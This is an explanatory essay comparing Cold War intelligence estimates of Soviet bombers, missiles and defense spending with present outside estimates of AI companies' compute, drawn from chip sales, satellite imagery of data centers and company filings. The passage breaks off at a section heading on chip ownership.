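# What Cold War estimates of Soviet defense output teach about monitoring AI compute from outside

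## What outsiders try to measure, then and now

From the early 1950s until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, American intelligence agencies estimated from outside, with little help from Soviet statistics, how many weapons the Soviet state built and what its armed forces cost. Researchers now try to estimate, also from outside, how much computing power, or "compute", the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have and what they do with it, using chip sales, satellite photographs, electricity capacity and company accounts. The Soviet estimates informed American defense budgets and arms control. Estimates of AI compute are beginning to matter for policy too, because some laws already impose duties based on the amount of compute used to train a model, and an international agreement might do the same.

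### Who estimated Soviet defense output, and for what

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did most of the economic work, partly because no other agency had claimed it. Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on the CIA's Soviet analysis, describes how the State Department kept political analysis, the military services kept military analysis, and both left science and, increasingly, economics to the new agency. The agencies pooled their views in National Intelligence Estimates, formal judgments that recorded any dissents.

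In 1951 Max Millikan, the economist who first ran the CIA's research office, set out the purposes of the agency's economic work, according to *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history by the retired agency economist Noren. Analysts should estimate the resources behind a military threat, find out where the enemy had invested them, infer intentions from that, look for ways to impair the enemy's capabilities, and compare the strength of East and West.

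Soviet macroeconomic statistics were, in Noren's words, "too few and too flawed" for estimating defense spending, and Western analysts did not believe the published defense budget, so the CIA made its own estimate. Its analysts used what the agency called the building-block method: they counted every unit and activity they could identify, priced each one and added up the results. They did this in both rubles and dollars. The ruble cost, at Soviet prices, measured the strain of defense on the Soviet economy, and its share of the country's total output was the defense burden. The dollar cost was what it would cost to reproduce the same forces at American prices, and analysts used it to compare the Soviet effort with the American one.

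The Pentagon regularly used the dollar figures. In 1977, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown called them the "best, single aggregated measure" of the two countries' defense efforts. Pentagon officials had earlier used them to ask whether defending the United States against a Soviet nuclear attack was worth the cost. For each extra dollar the Soviets spent on attack forces, the United States would have had to spend three dollars to protect 70 percent of its industry, while spending one dollar would have protected only 40 percent.

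Arms control officials also asked for estimates. In 1957 the CIA prepared a paper for Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's special assistant on arms control, on how recent Soviet disarmament proposals would affect the Soviet economy. It estimated that the proposals would release 2.5 million men from military service. In 1966 the CIA calculated for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that one set of planned reductions would lower Soviet military spending by 13 percent between 1965 and 1970.

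The economists also acted as a check on the military forecasters. Noren recounts that they once judged the projected numbers of Soviet-bloc fighters and air-defense missiles unrealistically high, given what the bloc's electronics industry could supply. Noren and his co-author Noel Firth believe, in a passage that Haines and Leggett quote, that without the spending estimates American defense spending "would have been much higher". Noren worked on Soviet economics at the agency, so he is not a neutral judge, but the air-defense case shows how the economists' work could have restrained spending.

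### Who estimates AI compute, and in what units

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total FLOP a company uses to produce a model. Inference compute is what it uses to run the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act.

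The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, which lists the British government among those who cite its work. Its researchers estimate how many AI chips the main designers have sold, who owns and uses them, and how much compute went into particular models. They base their estimates of chip sales on companies' earnings statements, press reports and industry analysts' estimates. For data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they look for announcements and news stories, then study commercial satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. Governments use such estimates and also supply some of the data for them, since customs records help show which countries the chips end up in.

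Companies use many kinds of chip, so estimators need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing rate. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The peak rate is a specification that chips don't reach in real work, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilization, the share of the peak rate achieved in practice, at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs.

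In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gave figures for five frontier labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable models. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The 90 percent interval for DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so outsiders cannot be certain whether its total or OpenAI's was larger.

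### The chain that both estimates share

Stripped of detail, the two kinds of estimate have the same form:

quantity = number of units × conversion factor × rate of use

The estimator then has to divide the quantity among purposes.

| Step | Soviet defense | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tanks, aircraft, ships, troops | Chips, or megawatts of data center power |
| Conversion factor | Rubles or dollars per unit | FLOP/s per chip, or H100e per megawatt |
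| Rate of use | Hours flown, days at sea | Utilization and running time |
| Division among purposes | Procurement, operations, research | Training, experiments, inference, other AI work |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's ImageGPT model shows how the multiplication works. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips do in a day. Epoch multiplied this by the V100's peak rate of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the 86,400 seconds in a day, and an assumed utilization of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI supplied only the chip and the number of days. Epoch's researchers had to assume the utilization and the number format, which affects the peak rate.

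A figure in H100e measures capacity, so it is the same whether the chips are busy or idle, just as a count of bombers is the same however often they fly.

Errors multiply along the chain just as the quantities do. Suppose that an estimator knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, which is typical of Epoch AI's sales figures, the computing rate per chip to within 1.2, utilization to within 1.3 (about the spread between 30 and 50 percent) and the share devoted to training to within 1.5. If all four errors point the same way, the error factor of the result is

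1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 3.5

and the truth may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 times the estimate. Usually some errors offset others. If the four are independent, one takes the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms, and the combined factor comes to about 1.9. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes a computerized version of this. The researchers draw many values for each uncertain factor, combine them and report the range that holds the middle 90 percent, conceding "some guesswork" in the ranges they start from.

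The lower figure holds only if the errors are independent, and across companies they often are not. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the model for Anthropic takes its mix of Nvidia chips and its allowance for server power from the model for OpenAI. A mistake in either assumption would push both companies' figures in the same direction, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

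The conversion factor deserves particular suspicion because analysts partly choose it. Estimates in rubles and dollars gave different pictures of the same Soviet forces, and in 1976 the CIA sharply raised its ruble estimate mainly because it had changed its mind about prices. Estimates of AI computing capacity also depend on the choice of measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for "agentic inference", or running models that carry out tasks, grew 4.6-fold. The second measure takes account of memory and communication between chips. Neither number is wrong, but a claim that "capacity" grew is not very informative unless it specifies the measure.

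### What makes the AI task easier

The largest difference is disclosure. The Soviet Union was a hostile state that treated its military production as secret. Most frontier labs buy or rent their compute from publicly traded companies, and they tend to announce large projects. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

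Some labs and their suppliers now also disclose their finances to investors, which Soviet tank factories did not have to do. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November, shortly before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) draws on an earlier version, which put the compute bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with less than a third of that estimated to have gone on serving customers. A supplier's accounts can be just as useful. Willison (2026) cites a passage in SpaceX's filing that says Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029.

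Even with these disclosures, estimators of AI compute still need a conversion step. They often know the spending and have to work out the number of chips, whereas the CIA could count many weapons and had to work out their cost. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on rented compute at about $3.6 billion a year and the price of one H100e at about $1.95 an hour. Dividing that spending by the price of renting one H100e for a full year (8,760 hours) gives about 209,000 H100e. The price is the more uncertain input, with a plausible range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour.

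Even audited companies' figures need careful reading. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Downing, whose headline refers to $800 billion in chip contracts, described the same filing within three days of each other. A week after the filing, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported commitments of about $895.4 billion from its first amendment, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The totals presumably cover different sets of contracts, and none measures chips in operation.

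Open evidence also lets estimators calculate the same quantity in separate ways. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's calculation from electrical power gives 1.74 million H100e and its calculation from cloud spending gives 1.64 million. That agreement is reassuring, but the two methods differ more for a year earlier, when they give 384,000 and 506,000.

All this applies best to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI is in a position similar to that of analysts of Soviet industry. It has no revenue model to work from and advises readers not to take its confidence intervals "too literally".

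### What makes it harder

Unlike a missile, which has one use, a chip can serve customers during the day and train a model at night, and its user often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other uses, such as recommending videos and advertisements. An outsider could therefore count every chip in a building correctly and still not know which lab uses them, or for what.

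Outside researchers estimating AI compute also have weaker tools than the CIA had. The CIA could draw on secret sources and on national technical means, the satellites and sensors that a state operates itself. In the 1950s it had eight or nine analysts following the Soviet bloc's chemical industries alone. Researchers on AI compute buy commercial images and read what others publish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems from public data, yet it estimates that these make up only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. It could estimate the missing share only by comparing its list with estimates of chip production and sales.

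AI compute is also growing much faster than Soviet defense spending did. The CIA thought in the early 1970s that Soviet defense spending was growing by 3 percent a year, and later revised this to 4 or 5 percent. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, though growth may be slowing somewhat, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A year-old estimate of Soviet spending was about 5 percent too low from growth alone, while a year-old estimate of AI capacity may be too low by a factor of three. Even a few months can matter. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which some 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter and only 12 million if it takes two.

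When capacity grows quickly, an error in estimating its level puts the estimate off by less time. If AI capacity triples every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is about one year ahead of or behind the true level. Soviet defense spending grew by 4 or 5 percent a year, so the same error would have put an estimate off by roughly 25 years.

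## Counting Soviet bombers and missiles

The first factor in the chain is the number of units, which American analysts could rarely observe for most of the 1950s. They saw Soviet weapons when the authorities put them on parade, or when a new plane took off from a factory runway in Moscow. Otherwise, they estimated how many weapons Soviet factories could make and how many Soviet leaders would want. These estimates led them to forecast a large bomber force and then a large missile force, neither of which appeared. After satellites began photographing the country in 1960, analysts could count some weapons directly.

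### The bomber gap

The Bison was a Soviet jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. On 13 July 1955, at the Aviation Day display in Moscow, American air attachés watched ten Bisons fly past, then nine, then nine more. Air Force intelligence analysts reasoned that if 28 aircraft were in the air at once, the Soviets had probably built about twice that number, according to a chapter by Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the CIA's collection of the estimates, the editor thinks that the same ten aircraft, probably all that existed, flew around the reviewing stand in different formations. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this theory.

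Analysts could not forecast the size of the bomber force from a parade alone, so they also estimated how many bombers the factory could build. All the Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow. Analysts worked out its floor space from captured German aerial photographs from the Second World War, and attachés reported any additions. The analysts then inferred a production rate by assuming the most efficient use of that space. They assumed that the plant worked two shifts and that its output would rise along a "learning curve" like those American aircraft companies used. They also assumed that the Soviets would build a second plant once the first had reached peak production. They forecast about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. If a single plant works only one shift, assuming two shifts and a second plant is enough to make such an estimate four times too high.

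The figure also looked right because it matched American targeting studies, which had found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States in the way analysts believed they intended. But those studies contained no evidence about what the Soviets were building.

In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 of the Bear, a turboprop heavy bomber. They expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. In the same document they admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us".

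The CIA's new high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, the U-2, made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July that year, five of them over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, photographs from the flights disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers.

Yet in January 1957 the agencies still projected a large buildup, to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960, although their estimate of the existing force, 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, had not changed in a year. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that the Soviets would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to go from 40 to 500 in the time available. The evidence pointed to production of two or three a month, a rate that had been roughly constant for some time. At that rate the Bison force would reach about 180.

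CIA economists had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their work on Soviet defense spending gave them access to the bomber data, and they knew from other industries how to read Soviet factory markings. In photographs taken near the Fili plant, they found Bisons with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, but the gaps suggested batches of five. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made. About as much time had passed between numbers 24 and 31 as between 22 and 24, too little for the plant to have built planes 25 to 29. The Air Force reasonably objected that the sample was small and replied that the missing numbers proved nothing, but its own figure of ten came from floor space and a guess about Soviet intentions.

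By 1958 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 100 and 125 heavy bombers and tankers in service, and expected no more than 200 by mid-1960. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies had projected between 1955 and 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it fielded at most 150, plus 50 configured as tankers. Garthoff credits the correction to CIA analysis of aircraft plants, helped by U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence. Kaplan thinks the argument was deadlocked until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, which let the agencies drop the bomber forecast without giving up their view of Soviet aims. The January 1957 estimate gives Kaplan's account some support, because by then U-2 photographs had led the agencies to correct their count of existing bombers but not their forecast.

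### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the SS-6. American estimates had been fairly good until then. Garthoff notes that between 1954 and early 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the test and Sputnik they brought the date forward, and in December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 100 deployed missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

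Test flights were the one thing analysts could count. They followed the flights by radar and intercepted radio signals, and could infer something about the pace of the program from the number of tests. A panel of American rocket specialists had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, so it concluded that the Soviets were proceeding deliberately and had no crash program.

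But test flights did not show how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. According to a formerly secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint, the agencies turned to production capacity for their next major estimate, approved in February 1960. They based the low end of the projected range directly on the output of one missile plant and the high end on the output of two. The Army and Navy preferred the low end. The State Department and the Air Force chose the high end for the period up to mid-1961, and the Air Force dissented in favor of still larger numbers for the period after that.

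In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single projection, so they printed three and added 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's director preferred the middle projection. The table shows this estimate with the ones before and after it. All figures are for launchers ready to fire.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
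|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 350 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |

Later American analysis put the true numbers at 4 in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963. The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high, a far larger error than any in the bomber estimates.

Analysts searched hard for the missing launchers, and by April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected sites. It could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible. The Air Force replied, correctly, that the Americans had not photographed enough of the country. The 24 U-2 flights had covered the two main test centers but missed most of the regions where the Soviets might have put missiles, and they ended when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers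 on 1 May 1960. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, countered with an estimate based on American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. An effort of that size should have left traces even in the evidence the CIA had.

Inlow's doubts did not lead the CIA to a low estimate. In June 1959 he and Edward Proctor, who had led the work on tail numbers, accepted as fact Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's claim that mass production of ICBMs had begun. The agencies knew their evidence was weak. In December 1960, in an estimate reprinted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, they called their projections of Soviet military power "far less certain than those on the Soviet economy".

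The last estimate before the missile estimates collapsed was the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, which the agencies approved on 7 June 1961. They still could not positively identify a launch site outside the test range. They believed they had "reasonably good evidence" of two to four launch complexes, though the Army and Navy called even this evidence tenuous. The main estimate was nevertheless that 50 to 100 launchers already existed, at 10 to 15 complexes. The estimators said they had based this on their sense of the program's pace and their judgment of how much they had probably missed. The Air Force put the number of launchers at 120 or more, while the Army and Navy put it at "a few".

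Most of the estimators' total was inference. They estimated that there were 10 to 15 complexes but had evidence of only two to four, so they were assuming that they had found about a fifth to a quarter of them. They thought a complex probably had four or six launchers, so the complexes they had evidence of would have held 8 to 24. The rest of the launchers in the estimate were ones they assumed they had missed.

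Adding an allowance for what one has missed is reasonable in principle. Researchers add one for the AI supercomputers missing from their public list, but they can check it against chip sales. In 1961 the agencies had no comparable total to check against, so each agency's allowance depended on what it already believed about Soviet plans.

Photographs from Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, soon made most of the allowance unnecessary. The first fully successful Corona mission, in August 1960, had brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, though less sharp ones. By the summer of 1961 coverage was wide enough for analysts to rule out many suspected sites, which either had nothing to do with ICBMs or were at an early stage of construction. Analysts identified two ICBM complexes in photographs taken in June and July.

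Other evidence also suggested that the Soviets had few ICBMs. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM program hardly existed. Analysts had also detected tests of a smaller missile, the SS-7. Unlike the older SS-6, it could stay fueled for long periods, which gave the Soviets a good reason to deploy very few SS-6s. On 21 September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers and said that the number would not rise much in the coming months.

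Those 10 to 25 launchers are almost exactly what the direct evidence in the June estimate had implied. The new range was still 2.5 to 6 times the true figure of four, but the error was now at most 21 launchers, too few to change the conclusion that the United States was ahead.

### Capacity and output

Both gaps came from treating what a factory could make as evidence of what it had made. Capacity sets only an upper limit on output, and the size of a plant doesn't show whether anyone decided to run it at full rate. In June 1961 the agencies calculated that one large plant could have produced 200 to 300 ICBMs by then, and they may have been right about its capacity. But the Soviets had four launchers because, as Garthoff explains, they had decided to wait for a better missile.

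Estimates of what the Soviets needed were no more reliable and could be wrong in either direction. From 1954 to early 1957 the agencies expected the force of medium-range jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They made a similar mistake with missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff blames these underestimates mainly on American analysts' habit of judging Soviet needs by American priorities. American officials cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, while Soviet leaders also worried about the American nuclear forces stationed near their borders.

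For AI compute, the number of chips a plant could make in a year and the number an unfinished data center could hold are both capacity figures. Chips delivered and buildings in operation are closer to a direct count. If buyers take every chip the factories can produce, capacity and output will be nearly equal, but an estimator has to establish that from sales. A third kind of figure, the compute a company would need to carry out its stated plans, is evidence of what the company wants. The figure of 500 bombers that analysts had in the 1950s was of this third kind.

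### What satellites could and could not count

By the mid-1960s the agencies could describe existing Soviet forces fairly well. Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, writes in an introduction to Steury's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996) that they were also growing confident of detecting any major new program. Predicting future forces remained harder, and for much of the 1960s the agencies underestimated the growth of the ICBM force.

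The improvement depended on the satellites' targets being large, immobile or slow to build. An SS-6 complex needed railway spurs and heavy equipment, and could cover many square miles. The missile silos that came later were smaller but also immobile. Launch sites took long enough to build that satellites could pass over them repeatedly, so one cloudy day or poor photograph did not matter much. Submarines moved, but they took a long time to build at a few shipyards and had to return to port.

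Because construction was slow, analysts could also forecast a short way ahead with little extra work. In March 1963 they counted about 600 completed launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and another 75 under construction, so they estimated that the force would level off at 700 to 750. It reached 709. Three years earlier, when they relied on a judgment of what the Soviets required, they had expected 250.

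Mobile missiles were harder to count. The CIA estimated in June 1961 that the Soviets kept their medium-range missiles in mobile units at a few bases and would probably scatter them to launch points in a war. An analyst who finds an empty launch point can't tell whether the launcher has moved or never existed. An analyst may also count one launcher twice if it appears at two places in photographs taken on different days, much as the same ten Bisons may have appeared in three formations.

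Stored missiles were even harder to count. Garthoff notes that the famous ICBM figures were all counts of launchers, and left out missiles in reserve or on their way from the factory. Missiles under a roof cannot be seen from above. A good count of launchers therefore gave analysts an upper limit on how many missiles the Soviets could fire at once, but the total number they owned remained uncertain.

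Nuclear warheads were small and easy to hide, so analysts again relied on capacity-based inference, estimating the stockpile from how much uranium and plutonium they thought the Soviets had produced. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, but according to Garthoff it had no stockpile of ready weapons. The agencies included an illustrative stockpile in their March 1956 bomber estimate but warned that the evidence did not justify "any specific estimate".

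Even a good count of large units could mislead analysts if they were wrong about how many soldiers each unit had. In the 1950s they estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, which Garthoff considers probably sound. They also assumed that the divisions were on average at 70 percent of full strength, a figure that later work cut roughly in half. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the armed forces had 3.6 million men, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate at the time. The CIA pressed the military services to justify their figures, but they could not justify many of them, and by May the agencies had accepted Khrushchev's number as substantially correct.

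## Counting AI chips and data centers

Large data centers suit satellite photography, as missile silos did, because they are big, stay in one place and take about two years to build. But the roof hides the chips, so outsiders have to estimate their number. They can estimate how many chips a data center could run from the building and the equipment around it, or how many chips have been sold from the chip designers' revenue. The first method gives the location of computing power, and the second gives the world total.

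### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centers with announcements and news stories, but it finds some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, its researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When they know only which county a site is in, they look through free, low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land and then buy sharper images of it.

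Observers can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. In the United States, the owner needs an air pollution permit for the generators, and the permit documents usually give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site, but the largest new data centers increasingly have much less, so an estimate of a site's power capacity based on the permit alone can be too low.

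Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling system indicates how much power the owner expects to use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates a unit's capacity to its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate

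IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The whole facility's power is estimated as IT power multiplied by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless better information is available.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between the power drawn by the computing equipment and the power drawn by the whole facility. If the facility draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, the equipment in this building would draw between 175 and 210 MW.

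Only part of that power reaches the AI chips. Ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment use the rest. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI therefore divides IT power by 1.74, so 100 MW leaves about 57 MW for the AI chips, enough for 57,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each. The last step is to convert the chips to H100e, using the H100's peak rate of 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

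This requires knowing which chips are in the building. The researchers usually don't know, so they infer the type from estimates of what the owner had bought by then, allowing one quarter for installation. The table shows how much the result depends on that inference. The power and H100e figures are Epoch AI's, from autumn 2026, and the last column is their ratio.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power, MW | H100e | H100e per MW |
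|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Omaha | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle draws the most power of the five but ranks third in computing capacity. A megawatt in Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as one at Horinger, so an estimator who measured power perfectly but misidentified the chips could still be off by that factor.

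The power estimate is also uncertain. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half what the model gives. The errors were smaller in the cases the researchers could check. The estimates were almost exact in the two cases with a documented cooling capacity, and were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value in the others. However, the researchers had tuned the model on those cases, which partly explains the match. Their broader analysis puts 80 percent of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4.

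Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because the figure was absurd for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error of the same kind. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside even though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

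The estimate is much firmer where several kinds of evidence exist. Six sources, including direct reports and both kinds of model, put the facility power of each building at Abilene between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Where announcements and images disagreed

Company announcements are useful for finding a site but unreliable for tracking its progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company and official announcements about two sites with images of them. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data center project, so the study uses similar methods and is not an independent test of them.

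In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before confirms this, showing disturbed earth inside the site's outline. On 21 April 2025 the company said the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

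Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said that an initial phase would be completed in December 2026. A database using the first date would have counted the 100 MW at least a year too early.

xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. An estimator who relied on the permit that month would have counted fewer than half of the turbines. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

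Power equipment at the same site was easier to interpret. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a planned substation northwest of the building. The study's author saw another of about the same size to the southeast and inferred that it would also supply 150 MW, which agrees with what the utility had announced. Including a small existing connection, the utility's figures total 300 MW. The cooling model gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus. That range includes the correct value but is too wide to be much use without the utility's figures.

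### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter but not the number of chips it sells. To estimate that number, Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price.

Dividing revenue by price gives only a rough chip count, because the price is uncertain. Reported prices for an H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server's cost. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion outside China from its Hopper generation, which consists of the H100 and the similar H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

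Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwells, again excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only 2 percent below Huang's, but its share of older chips is too high. Since a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's estimate of computing power is about 7 percent too low.

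That is very close for an outside estimate, but Epoch AI had used Huang's statement to help set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, so the Blackwell figure, which is off by 15 percent, is the better test. Ordinary mistakes can also affect the estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the code for Nvidia at one point used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip count too low.

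The evidence for the other designers varies. Google designs its own TPU chips and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI revenue and estimates a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some volumes of its Trainium chips, and its large data centers set a minimum, but Epoch AI is least confident in this estimate. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, who disagree. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is better documented than Amazon or Huawei because its shares trade in Shanghai. Its annual report lists 117,436 units sold in 2025, from which Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips that aren't meant for data centers.

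The resulting world total leaves out chips from the remaining designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10 percent of computing power. It includes chips that owners have since retired or have received but not yet installed.

### The ceiling set by chip factories

A modern AI chip needs silicon from an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step that joins the two. Epoch AI has estimated the world supply of each and how much of it the chips in its sales data would have used.

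Epoch AI estimates silicon production from the accounts of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometer process was $8.01 billion. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, the disk of silicon from which chips are cut, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's wafer counts for 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. Epoch AI also has to allow for the roughly ten weeks between the factory finishing the silicon and the designer selling the chip.

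This is the same kind of evidence that misled analysts of Soviet bombers, but here it sets an upper limit on sales estimates. If the estimated sales would have required more wafers or memory than the factories produced, the estimate must be too high. This check can't detect an estimate that is too low, because the leftover wafers could have gone into other products or into stock. The stock can be large. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s on hand at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China. Estimates of how much of the supply each designer used are based on sales figures, so any error in those figures carries through, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

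### Who owns the chips

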